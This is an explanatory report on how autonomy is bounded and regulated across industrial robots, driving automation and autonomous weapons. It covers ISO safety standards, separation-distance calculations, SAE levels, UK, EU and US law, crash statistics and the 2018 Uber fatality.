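A fence keeps people out of the space the arm can reach. People can still enter through the gate, so integrators fit it with an interlock, a switch that triggers a protective stop when the gate is opened. Closing the gate must not be enough to restart the robot, because a worker might still be inside. Someone has to reset the system deliberately, from a place where they can see that no one is inside.

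The fence is now only one safeguard among many. The 2011 edition required just a few safety functions, while the new Part 1 requires more than twenty, according to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*. Each function has to meet a reliability grade, its performance level, on a scale from a to e. At level d, for instance, the chance of a dangerous failure must be below one in a million per hour. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* gives these default levels:

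| Safety function | What it does | Default level |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Ends all hazardous functions when a person presses the button | c |
| Protective stop | Ends hazardous functions when a safeguard detects a problem | d |
| Enabling function | Stops the robot if a person lets go of a hand-held switch | d |
| Reduced speed | Holds the robot to 250 mm per second or less | d |

The red emergency stop button has the lowest grade in the table, although most people think of it as the main protection. Safety engineers treat it as a backup because it helps only if somebody notices the danger and reaches it in time, whereas the automatic protective stop has to work when nobody is watching. An integrator can depart from these defaults only after a more thorough risk assessment. The 2025 edition also eases the control requirements for a class of very weak robots that pose no significant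 hazard.

Fences take up a lot of floor space and rule out any job that needs a person and a robot at the same workpiece. In 2016 ISO therefore published a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, on robots that share a workspace with people. It describes four methods: monitored stop, hand guiding, speed and separation monitoring, and power and force limiting. ISO incorporated most of the specification into the 2025 revision of ISO 10218.

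With a monitored stop, the robot halts before a person enters the shared area and stays still while they are there. Its motors keep their power, but a safety function watches for movement and intervenes if the arm drifts. Once the person leaves, the robot can resume where it stopped. This suits a worker who loads a part every few minutes. With hand guiding, the worker steers the arm directly and the robot adds strength.

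### The separation distance

Speed and separation monitoring lets a person and a moving robot share a space as long as they stay far enough apart. Sensors track the gap, and the robot slows or stops when it becomes too small. The specification calls the smallest allowed gap the protective separation distance. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, reproduce its formula:

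S<sub>p</sub> = S<sub>h</sub> + S<sub>r</sub> + S<sub>s</sub> + C + Z<sub>d</sub> + Z<sub>r</sub>

Here S<sub>h</sub> is how far the person moves before the robot stops, S<sub>r</sub> is how far the robot moves before it reacts, and S<sub>s</sub> is how far it moves while braking. The other three terms are allowances. C is how far a hand or arm can enter the sensor's field before the sensor detects it, Z<sub>d</sub> is the uncertainty about the person's position, and Z<sub>r</sub> is the uncertainty about the robot's position.

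Suppose a person walks towards a robot at 1.6 metres per second while the robot moves towards them at 1 metre per second. The robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.3 seconds to stop, covering 0.15 metres as it brakes. The three allowances total 0.2 metres.

| Term | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Person's movement, S<sub>h</sub> | 1.6 m/s × (0.1 s + 0.3 s) | 0.64 m |
| Robot's movement before reacting, S<sub>r</sub> | 1.0 m/s × 0.1 s | 0.10 m |
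| Robot's braking distance, S<sub>s</sub> | measured for this robot and load | 0.15 m |
| Allowances, C + Z<sub>d</sub> + Z<sub>r</sub> | depends on sensors and robot | 0.20 m |
| Separation distance, S<sub>p</sub> | sum | 1.09 m |

The robot must therefore begin to stop before the gap falls below 1.09 metres. The person covers more than half of that distance by walking while the robot reacts and brakes. Slowing the robot helps mostly by shortening the time it needs to stop. At 0.5 metres per second, with the same braking strength, it would stop in 0.15 seconds over about 4 centimetres, and the required distance would drop to roughly 0.69 metres.

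The figure of 1.6 metres per second is a conventional walking speed. COVR's test protocol *Test Robot Arm for Maintaining a Safe Distance to Humans* (2021) uses it where the system cannot safely monitor the person's speed. ISO's standard on approach speeds, *Safety of machinery -- Positioning of safeguards* (2010), explicitly excludes running, jumping and falling. A person running at 4 metres per second would cover the 1.09 metres in less than 0.3 seconds, while the robot needs 0.4 seconds to stop. The calculation therefore guarantees safety only if people behave as assumed, and the integrator must make running unlikely, perhaps by placing a bench in the way.

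The distance can be a constant based on worst-case speeds, or the system can recalculate it from moment to moment, which wastes less of the robot's time. In one sorting task that Himmelsbach and colleagues cite, safety zones that grew and shrank with the speeds of robot and worker cut completion time by 10%. They also want to save time by letting delivery carts come closer than people, since a collision with a cart would cost only money. Existing sensors cannot tell the two apart, so the robot slows down for both. The team's thermal cameras detected people up to 4 metres away. However, the system could mistake a person for a cart and apply the shorter distance.

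### When the robot may touch people

Power and force limiting allows a robot to touch people as long as it does not injure them. It needs no fence, which explains much of its appeal to smaller firms. The standard distinguishes two kinds of contact. In transient contact, the robot bumps into someone who can move away, as when its arm brushes a worker's shoulder. In quasi-static contact, the robot clamps a body part against something fixed, such as a hand against a table, and the pressure continues until the robot lets go.

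IBF Solutions explains that ISO 10218-2 limits both force and pressure because either can injure a person. Force usually matters more when a broad, padded arm hits someone, and pressure matters more when an edge does. A push of 100 newtons spread over 10 square centimetres produces a pressure of 10 newtons per square centimetre, while the same push through a corner of 0.1 square centimetres produces 1,000. The robot's settings are the same in both cases, so the integrator has to measure contact with the actual tool and workpiece.

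The limits in ISO/TS 15066 are based partly on research into pain. Its bibliography includes a University of Mainz study of people's sensitivity to pain from contact with machines. ISO warned in 2016 that it expected the limits to change. They are linked more directly to harm than most measures of autonomy are, because what the inspector measures is close to what injures people.

### Where injuries happen

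Accident data suggest that people are most at risk when they have to work inside the limits. Larry Layne, a researcher at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, searched the national census of fatal work injuries for deaths involving robots. His *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (2023) found 41 deaths. Stationary robots accounted for 83% of them. In 78% of cases a robot moving under its own power struck the victim, and many of those deaths occurred during maintenance.

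*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) examined serious, mostly nonfatal injuries. It identified 77 robot accidents in the severe injury reports that US employers filed with OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots caused 54 of these, often amputating fingers, and mobile robots caused 23, mostly breaking bones in the legs and feet. According to OSHA's technical manual, many robot accidents happen during programming, maintenance, testing, set-up or adjustment rather than during normal production.

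These numbers are small, and a keyword search misses any report that describes a robot as a "machine". Nobody counted the hours people spent near robots, so the studies cannot show how much more dangerous an hour of repair is than an hour of production. Still, the pattern counts against using autonomy in use as a proxy for danger. A fenced cell is most autonomous during normal production, when nobody is inside. During repairs, people direct much more of what the robot does, but they are also within its reach. The 250 mm per second limit and the hand-held enabling switch exist largely for this kind of work.

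### Robots that move about

A fence around a robot arm works because the arm is bolted in place, so ISO 10218-2 leaves out the hazards of mobility when an arm is mounted on a driverless truck or other mobile platform. Driverless industrial trucks have their own standard, ISO 3691-4, from a different ISO committee. It relies mainly on sensors that detect people in the truck's path, and on dividing the site into zones according to who may enter and how much room they have to get out of the way. The truck's permitted speed can vary by zone. A firm that puts an arm on a truck has to combine both standards and assess the hazards that neither covers alone, such as an arm that sticks out beyond the area the truck's sensors cover.

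For a mobile platform, the draft robot vocabulary treats the maximum space as everywhere it could theoretically travel. Markers on floors and walls can restrict that space, as can software limits in the robot's internal map. A software limit works only if the robot can locate itself accurately. An inspector can check a fence by measuring it, but checking a software limit requires testing the robot's navigation and finding out who can edit the map.

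Stopping distance also becomes less predictable. A truck travelling at 1.5 metres per second and braking at 1 metre per second squared needs about 1.1 metres to stop. If a wet floor halves its braking, it needs about 2.25 metres. The separation formula still applies in principle, but the braking term depends on the load and the state of the floor as well as on the machine.

### Robots that learn

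The effect of machine learning on these limits depends on where the robot uses it. If a learned model decides how to grip a component, a separate safety controller can still enforce the arm's speed and space limits, and a bad decision ruins a component. But the limits themselves depend on the learned model being right if the robot uses it to detect people.

*Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* describes a framework that uses deep learning to locate people in the shared workspace and lets the robot run at the highest speed allowed for their position. This shortens production cycles, because integrators usually set one constant speed, low enough for the worst collision possible at that workplace. However, the separation formula does not account for people the system fails to detect. Its Z<sub>d</sub> term covers only errors in a person's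 measured position. Performance levels are meant to address failures of the safety system, but they work best for faults whose rate engineers can estimate, such as a broken wire. It is much harder to estimate how often a neural network will overlook a kneeling worker in an unusual jacket.

The EU's new Machinery Regulation, Regulation 2023/1230, addresses both learning and mobility. A note for the Northern Ireland Assembly confirms that it will apply from 20 January 2027, replacing the 2006 Machinery Directive. Its definition of machinery includes software that works as a safety component. IoT M2M Council's *EU Agrees Embedded Tech Regulatory Changes* identifies the treatment of "self-evolving" systems as the crucial question for AI. If a safety function uses machine learning with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour, the manufacturer cannot self-certify the machine and must have an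 independent body assess that function.

The Regulation also limits what such a machine may learn to do. The control system must not take the machine beyond its defined task and movement space, it must record data on safety-related decisions, and people must be able to correct the machine at any time. In effect, this extends the restricted space to behaviour that the manufacturer cannot fully list in advance. The term "self-evolving" may cause problems, however, because it most naturally describes a system that keeps learning after it is sold. Manufacturers have an obvious reason to argue that the term excludes a detector whose parameters never change after training, even though such a detector can miss a person just as easily.

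For autonomous mobile machinery, the law requires either an enclosed zone with guards or protective devices, or equipment on the machine that detects people and obstacles. Where relevant, the machine also needs a supervisory function that lets a person receive information from a distance and stop the machine, restart it or move it to a safe position. The supervisor does not drive the machine and only has to be able to intervene. The machine must not run in autonomous mode while the supervisory function is inactive.

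The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the rules again before they took effect. It amended the Machinery Regulation and has been in force since 27 July 2026. Until then, AI in machinery was subject to both the Machinery Regulation and the high-risk requirements of the EU AI Act. The amendment moved machinery to a part of the AI Act where those requirements do not apply directly. As a result, a manufacturer should not need a separate assessment under the AI Act, according to the French body EUROGIP. The Commission has until August 2028 to write AI safeguards into the Machinery Regulation. In the meantime, manufacturers may rely on standards developed for the AI Act, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026).

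Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, object that standards cannot create protections which the law does not guarantee. They imagine a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind some boxes. Nobody can tell afterwards whether the sensors or the training data were at fault, because the system kept no record. Their worry about the delay is reasonable, but the gap is narrower than this example suggests. From January 2027 the Machinery Regulation's own requirements, including the duty to record safety decisions, will apply to self-evolving safety systems. They would cover the forklift's braking system unless it did not count as self-evolving or did not count as a safety component. Ståhl and Romani also warn that a narrower definition of a safety component could exclude AI-supported braking.

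The change from the old directive to the Regulation also affects ISO 10218. On 7 September 2026, the EU listed the 2025 edition as a harmonised standard under the directive, so a manufacturer who follows it can presume that a robot meets the corresponding legal requirements. The directive will apply for only a few more months, so the standard will presumably need a new listing under the Regulation.

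### Humanoid robots

Nearly all of these methods assume that a stopped machine is safe. A two-legged robot stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its balance. If a protective stop cuts their power, the robot may fall on the person the stop was meant to protect. A humanoid 1.7 metres tall could hit someone standing 1.7 metres away as it toppled, well beyond the 1.09 metres in the earlier calculation. The robot could instead crouch or sit before it switches off, but its software would then have to keep working throughout the emergency.

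Standards bodies have been debating since 2025 whether to regulate humanoids as a category or to regulate the property that makes them dangerous. ISO's draft vocabulary defines a humanoid by appearance, as a robot with a body, head and limbs, "looking and moving like a human". That definition may suit a vocabulary, but a safety rule based on it would leave out other robots that can fall over, such as four-legged robots and machines that balance on two wheels.

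A separate ISO project, ISO 25785-1, instead covers industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", whatever their shape. An inspector could tell whether a robot belongs in that group by cutting its power and seeing whether it stays up. A study group at the engineering association IEEE also made stability a priority in 2025, but it was also concerned that people may expect a robot that looks human to see, understand and react as a person would, and so stand too close to it.

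Some early deployments have avoided the problem by returning to the oldest method, keeping robots and people apart. Digit, a two-legged robot made by the US company Agility Robotics, began its commercial warehouse work in a separate area.

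## How driving automation is classified

Unlike factory robots, cars can't be kept away from people, so engineers and lawmakers have concentrated on whether the person or the machine is driving at any given moment. Most of them use the six levels of J3016, a document first issued in 2014 by the engineering association SAE International. Several scales for AI agents have since copied it.

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) uses the term "driving automation" rather than "autonomous". It argues that a car is cooperative, not self-sufficient, if it depends on outside communication for important functions, and that even the most advanced system obeys its users' commands and does not govern itself.

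### The driving task and the fallback

J3016 starts from the dynamic driving task, which is everything a driver does in real time: steering, controlling speed, watching the road, responding to what happens there, planning manoeuvres and signalling. The task excludes choosing the destination and the time of travel, so an automated taxi can perform all of it even when the passenger picks the destination.

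A system counts as driving automation only if it performs at least part of the driving task on a sustained basis. Adaptive cruise control qualifies because it keeps a distance from the car in front. Conventional cruise control does not, because it holds a speed regardless of that car. Automatic emergency braking does not qualify either, because it acts only for a moment and does not change the driver's role.

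The fallback is the response when the system fails or the car is about to leave the conditions it can handle. Either a person takes over the driving, or the person or the system brings the car to a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. In one of SAE's examples, a driverless vehicle in a city centre develops a fault, turns on its hazard lights, parks on the shoulder and calls for help.

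Those conditions are the operational design domain. They can include the type of road, the weather, the light, the speed, the area and whether the road has lane markings. A narrow domain makes a high level of automation much easier to reach. Driverless airport shuttles have operated at level 4 for decades because they run on a fixed course behind barriers. Their autonomy is bounded in much the same way as a fenced robot's. A company may also restrict a service to the districts where it expects to make money, so the limits do not always reflect what the technology can do.

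| Level | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Fallback | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | System does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | System | System | Person, on request | Limited |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | System | System | System | Unlimited |

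The step from level 2 to level 3 matters most to lawyers. A level 2 driver has to supervise constantly, even if the car is doing all the steering and braking. At level 3 the person can stop watching the road, but must take over if the system alerts them or if something obviously breaks, such as the suspension. The system should keep driving for at least several seconds after the alert. At level 4 nobody has to take over. If the person sleeps through an alert that the motorway is ending, the car will park itself. A level 5 system could drive anywhere that a typical driver could, though it might still have to pull over in a blizzard.

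SAE International revised its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* in September 2026. The new edition keeps the six levels but replaces their short names with plainer descriptions. Level 2, formerly "partial driving automation", is now described as driver support for steering and speed "with continual driver supervision necessary". The document also states that it is not a safety standard.

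### What a level does not measure

SAE describes levels as "assigned, rather than measured". No set of tests can conclusively establish a system's level, so the manufacturer assigns one according to how it intends the system and the person to share the work. Failures do not automatically change the level. A level 5 system is still level 5 if it meets a road it cannot handle, and a level 4 test car stays at level 4 even when a test driver has to watch it constantly.

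SAE says its levels are nominal, meaning the numbers label categories without ranking them. Level 4 is therefore not "better" than level 3, and there is no level 2.5. Each level applies to a feature rather than a whole car, so one car may have level 1 cruise control, a level 3 traffic-jam feature and level 4 parking. The level does not indicate how well a feature drives.

A driver-assistance system that works on almost any road in the country but needs the driver to watch is level 2, while a driverless taxi that operates only in a single city is level 4.

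| | Driver-assistance system | Driverless taxi |
|---|---|---|
| Level | 2 | 4 |
| Where it works | Almost anywhere | One city |
| Who watches the road | Driver, at all times | System |
| If a sensor fails at speed | Driver takes over at once | Taxi brings itself to a safe stop |
| If the road leads out of the city | Carries on | Stops or turns back |

The level 2 system may well be more versatile than the taxi, since it can handle mountain roads and villages that the taxi has never encountered, but its maker does not claim that it can drive safely without a person. Suppose that each system drives 10,000 miles in a month and that people intervene five times with each. The taxi's five interventions might resemble another of SAE's examples, in which a car stops in front of a large object, and a remote assistant looks through its cameras, sees an empty bag and tells it to proceed. Although the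 number of interventions is the same, the driver-assistance system needed someone's attention for all 10,000 miles, whereas the taxi needed it for a few minutes. If the taxi had relied on remote staff to perform the fallback, even occasionally, it would have been level 3.

A level therefore records something close to permitted autonomy. It helps determine whether the driver or the system is responsible for braking, but is much less useful for predicting whether the car will hit someone.

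Few people outside the profession read the levels as SAE intends. *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) reports that they "continue to be referred to in an ordinal manner" despite SAE's warning. It cites a survey from before the first level 3 car reached the European market, in which 92% of European consumers believed they could already buy a self-driving car. Some newer level 2 systems initiate lane changes themselves and let drivers take their hands off the wheel, which makes them even harder to tell from level 3. Experts can also disagree about the labels. The paper lists lane keeping assistance under level 1, while SAE excludes it from the levels because it intervenes only momentarily. The paper probably means a system that continuously keeps the car centred, which many people also call lane keeping assistance.

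Germany's highway research institute, BASt, has proposed three modes for the public instead: assisted, automated and autonomous. With these, drivers can at least tell whether they are responsible. Kim and colleagues held a workshop with seven experts to discuss what drivers, manufacturers and policymakers need from a classification, and concluded that it would be hard to devise a clearly better one.

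### Britain's self-driving test

Under the UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a vehicle passes the self-driving test if its maker designed or adapted it to travel autonomously and it can do so safely and legally. A vehicle travels autonomously when its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". A level 2 car cannot pass, however well it drives, because its driver must monitor it in this way.

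The test considers design intent, as SAE does, but also requires the car to drive well enough. Ministers must write safety principles aimed at a standard at least as high as that of "careful and competent human drivers". They must assess each vehicle for particular locations and circumstances, similar to an operational design domain, so the same car can pass on motorways but fail in town. The authorisation must specify these locations and circumstances.

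The Act distributes responsibility among several parties:

- The authorised self-driving entity, usually the manufacturer or developer, is responsible for ensuring that the vehicle continues to pass the test.
- The user-in-charge is a person in the vehicle who could take control but is not controlling it while the feature is on.
- A licensed operator deals with problems on journeys that have no user-in-charge.

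Under provisions that UK Parliament (2024) enacted but that are not yet in force, a user-in-charge will generally not commit an offence because of how the car drives itself. If the car commits a traffic infraction, ministers can suspend or withdraw its authorisation. The provisions give the regulator a named company to pursue, which J3016 does not do.

Most of this is still to come. The government's consultation on the draft safety principles, *Automated vehicles* (2026), opened on 17 June. CMS expects the authorisation scheme and the rest of the Act to be in place in the second half of 2027 (*UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*). A separate permit scheme for automated passenger services, open since 15 May 2026, allows trials with or without a safety driver.

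*Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) reports that Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London on 3 September, in cars that Transport for London had licensed as ordinary private hire vehicles rather than through the permit process. No operator in London had completed even the first stage of that process at the time. Whatever the software can do, the private hire licence requires a licensed driver to sit at the wheel, be ready to intervene and remain legally responsible for the whole journey.

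The national government issues the permit, though Transport for London must consent. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) calls for the city to have the licensing power, as it does for taxis.

### American rules and the UN regulation

US law uses SAE's levels more directly. SAE notes that some state legislation defines "autonomous" to mean roughly level 3 and above. Nevada's statute refers to levels 3, 4 and 5 by number, and California's permit rules also start at level 3. California issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one, and commercial deployment, and requires none of them for level 2 features. Texas had much lighter rules until 2025, when it passed a law requiring state authorisation for commercial services without a human driver.

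The federal government regulates the vehicles themselves but does not approve them before sale. Its main source of information on automated driving is a 2021 order from the road safety agency, NHTSA, that requires companies to report crashes. The order covers levels 2 to 5. Since NHTSA amended it in June 2025, if the only consequence of a crash is that a vehicle needs towing, companies must report it when the car was using an automated driving system (levels 3 to 5), but not when it was using a level 2 system.

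A UN vehicle standards forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules take two legal forms because countries belong to different treaties. One is a global technical regulation, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) says takes effect only through each country's own rulemaking. The other is UN Regulation No. 185, under a 1958 treaty whose members recognise each other's vehicle approvals. The United Nations received the draft of this regulation on 28 July and will treat it as adopted six months after notifying members, unless they block it (United Nations, 2026). It therefore cannot be binding before late January 2027.

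Neither text prescribes particular sensors or speeds. The manufacturer must run a safety management system, test the vehicle in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and write a safety case. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes the safety case as evidence that the system can safely perform the entire dynamic driving task. The manufacturer must also monitor its vehicles after sale and fit them with a data recorder, according to Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026). Siddartha Khastgir, quoted in University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), calls the approach "technology neutral and use-case agnostic". This flexibility gives assessors a good deal of discretion. By October, officials and industry had held a workshop on how to apply the rules.

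The phrase "entire dynamic driving task" comes from J3016 and again places the boundary between levels 2 and 3. Level 2 systems fall under a separate UN regulation on driver control assistance.

### The incentive to claim a lower level

If the heaviest duties start at level 3 and manufacturers assign the level, a company can avoid those duties by calling its system level 2. The longest-running dispute about this concerns Tesla, whose Full Self-Driving software steers, brakes and follows a route through city streets but requires the driver to watch throughout.

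In letters to California's Department of Motor Vehicles in 2020, Tesla classified the city-streets feature as level 2 and expected the final release to stay at that level. It pointed out that the system could not reliably handle road debris, emergency vehicles or construction zones, so the driver had to handle them. Tesla therefore did not need a testing permit for the feature and did not have to report how often drivers took over.

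William Widen, a law professor, and Philip Koopman, an engineer, argued in *Autonomous Vehicle Regulation and Trust* (2022) that J3016 classifies a system by its design intent, and that Tesla had told the public for years that it was building cars that would drive themselves. On this view, Tesla's customers were supervising a level 4 prototype without the training that professional test drivers get. J3016 partly supports this argument, because a level 4 test car does not become level 2 when someone supervises it. But the standard also leaves it to the manufacturer to state the intent, and it has no procedure for cases where a company's lawyers tell a regulator one thing and its chief executive promises customers another.

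The Department instead challenged Tesla's marketing. In 2022 it accused the company of misleading buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and an administrative judge agreed in December 2025. Tesla replied that no customer had come forward to complain, and it had argued throughout that it told drivers to stay attentive. The Department gave Tesla time to change its advertising. In February 2026 it announced that it would not suspend Tesla's licence to sell cars in California, because the company had stopped using "Autopilot" to market them there.

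A low automation level also does not protect a company from being sued. In August 2025 a Miami jury held Tesla one-third responsible for a 2019 crash in which a car on Autopilot killed a young woman, and ordered the company to pay about $243 million. Tesla blamed the driver, who had been looking for a dropped phone and had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's speed control.

British law would also leave a supervised system outside the authorisation scheme, but it makes the ambiguity harder to exploit because a company that chose the lower level could not lawfully market its vehicle as self-driving. According to the law firm Weightmans, section 79 of the Act makes it an offence to market an unauthorised vehicle in a way likely to make people think it can drive itself. The government has also proposed reserving terms such as "self-driving" and "driverless" for authorised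 vehicles.

### Disengagements and crash rates

Levels of driving automation do not measure performance, so regulators need a separate measure. California chose disengagements, which occur when a car leaves automated mode because the technology failed or because safety required the driver to take over. Companies testing under its permits have had to report each year how many they had, and newspapers used the reports to rank companies by miles per disengagement.

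A company's disengagement rate depends heavily on where it tests and how cautious its drivers are. Suppose company A has 10 disengagements in 100,000 miles on quiet suburban roads, and company B has 50 in 100,000 miles in a crowded city centre. If 5 of A's disengagements would have ended in a crash if the driver had not taken over, and only 2 of B's, then A's cars were more dangerous, even though they disengaged a fifth as often and drove on easier roads. The totals are not enough to establish this, because working out what would have happened requires simulating each event.

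Companies can also game the measure easily. The easiest way is to tell test drivers to wait a little longer before taking over, which improves the score immediately but is dangerous. In 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles proposed replacing the disengagement reports with data on system failures, hard braking and vehicles that get stuck.

Crashes are harder to hide and closer to what regulators care about. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has published the most detailed comparisons with human drivers. Its researchers divide the number of crashes by the miles driven with nobody at the wheel, then compare this rate with that of human drivers in the same areas. The crash data come mostly from reports that companies must file with NHTSA, and the human figures come from police records and official traffic estimates. Because people often do not report minor crashes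 to the police, the researchers adjust the human injury figures upwards.

Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo studied 7.1 million miles of driving in 2024 and found that the company's cars had 0.6 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, about 80% fewer than the 2.8 for human drivers. The gap was smaller for all crashes reported to the police, at 2.1 against 4.7. Their 2025 study covered 56.7 million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, and broke the results down by type of crash. Injury crashes with pedestrians were 92% less frequent than for human drivers, those with cyclists 82%, and those between vehicles at intersections 96%. Crashes with a suspected serious injury were 85% less frequent, but there were so few that the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 99%.

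Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re checked the pattern against a different source, liability claims. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars led to 9 claims for property damage and 2 for injury. Based on Swiss Re's data, human drivers would have led to about 78 and 26 over the same distance. Claims do not depend on whether anyone called the police, and they partly reflect who was at fault.

Waymo staff took part in all three studies, though outsiders can check much of the crash data. A more serious limitation is that the results apply only to the places and conditions where the taxis drove. The London Assembly Transport Committee is not convinced that safety claims based on American cities will carry over to London's complex road network. Its concern is reasonable, because a crash rate depends on the operational design domain as well as the system.

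Deaths are too rare for these mileages to settle much. If human drivers cause r deaths per mile, the chance that an equally dangerous system drives n miles without a death is about e<sup>−rn</sup>. For that chance to fall to 5%, rn must be about 3. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research institute RAND used an American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in *Driving to Safety* (2016), which gives

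n = 3 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. Waymo's 56.7 million miles is about a fifth of that.

Crash rates for level 2 systems are even harder to interpret. Tesla reported one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot in use in the third quarter of 2025, and gave the national average as one per 702,000 miles. But drivers use Autopilot mostly on motorways, where crashes are rarer for everyone, and the two figures count different kinds of crash. Tesla's figure also describes the system and an attentive driver together, so it doesn't show how the software would perform alone or what happens when the driver stops paying attention.

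### When the supervisor is not watching

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. It was the first time an automated test car had killed a pedestrian. An operator was behind the wheel, and her job was to watch the road and take over if necessary.

The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds in its 2019 report. The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when it was about 110 metres away. Its software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and discarded her previous movements each time the label changed, so it could not predict that she would cross its path. It could not label her a pedestrian because Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians away from a crossing. With 1.2 seconds left, the software detected the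 danger, but delayed its response for one second. Uber had built in this delay to prevent false alarms from causing sudden braking, and relied on the operator to deal with emergencies. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking while its system was driving.

The operator had been watching a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the crash. A car at that speed can brake to a halt in roughly 30 metres, so an attentive driver would have had time to stop.

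The Board named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for weak risk assessment, poor supervision of its operators and doing little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a machine that usually works. Uber had earlier cut the crew from two people to one, and although a camera filmed the operators, managers rarely looked at the recordings. The Board also called Arizona's oversight of testing insufficient. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

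The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had described the underlying problem 35 years earlier. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which dealt mainly with industrial plants, she observed that designers automate a job because they think people do it unreliably, then ask a person to check that the automation is working. Experiments had shown that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where very little happens. Operators also get out of practice because the machine does the routine work, yet they have to take over when something unusual goes wrong. Bainbridge did not think making operators keep a log would help, because they can write down the numbers without noticing what they are. People who approve the actions of software agents are similarly tempted to do so without examining them.

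Her argument implies that supervision may get worse as a system improves. A driver who has to correct a car only every 5,000 miles has much less reason to stay alert than one who has to correct it every mile, and may be less prepared when a correction is needed. A level 2 system that seldom makes mistakes could therefore be more dangerous than one that makes them often, at least until it is good enough to do without the driver.

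Many companies now monitor the driver's eyes and hands, but a camera can only establish that someone is facing the road. Under Britain's Act, a car that may ask its user-in-charge to take over must be able to cope if that person never responds. The request must be noticeable to anyone who could legally be in that seat, including people with disabilities, and must leave enough time to respond. The car must keep driving safely in the meantime.

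## How autonomous weapons are defined

Most definitions of autonomous weapons depend on who chooses the target, whereas the standards for cars depend on who is driving. How the weapon moves matters little. A drone that takes off, navigates and lands by itself is not an autonomous weapon if a person picks everything it attacks, while a gun bolted to a ship's deck can be one if it chooses its own targets.

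### Selecting and engaging targets

The main US text is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. Under the Directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Engaging a target means using force against it. A weapon still counts as autonomous when a supervisor can override it, because it will fire if the supervisor does nothing.

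A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected. It may find, track and rank possible targets and time the shot. The operator can select a specific group, such as three tanks on a road, but not a whole class of targets. A drone sent to destroy any tank of a certain model is therefore autonomous.

The classification determines who must approve the weapon. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, and so are supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks, provided they target objects and not people. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review for urgent military need, and Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the Pentagon to limit such waivers. It also noted that the 2023 edition of the directive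 had dropped the word "human" before "operator", although the glossary still defines an operator as a person.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines autonomous weapons in almost the same words as the Pentagon, but for a different purpose. Its current definition, quoted in Sari (2026), *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, covers weapons that select and engage one or more targets without human intervention. The Pentagon uses its definition to determine which officials review a weapon, while the ICRC wants a treaty to restrict the weapons its definition covers. ICRC (2026) recommends banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and limiting the others to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as enemy missiles and warplanes.

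The newest text comes from UN talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty. On 4 September 2026, a group of government experts adopted a report by consensus, and paragraph 25 describes lethal autonomous weapons. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) reproduces the main sentence, which covers any set of weapons and technical components that, without an operator intervening, "is capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with fatal results.

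All three texts depend on the word "select", which has no agreed meaning. Sari, a professor of international law, points out that an operator generally describes a category of target, and the weapon searches for objects that match. If selection includes choosing the category, no weapon selects targets entirely alone, but if it means only finding a particular object, the weapon does all of it.

### A landmine, a ship's gun and a loitering munition

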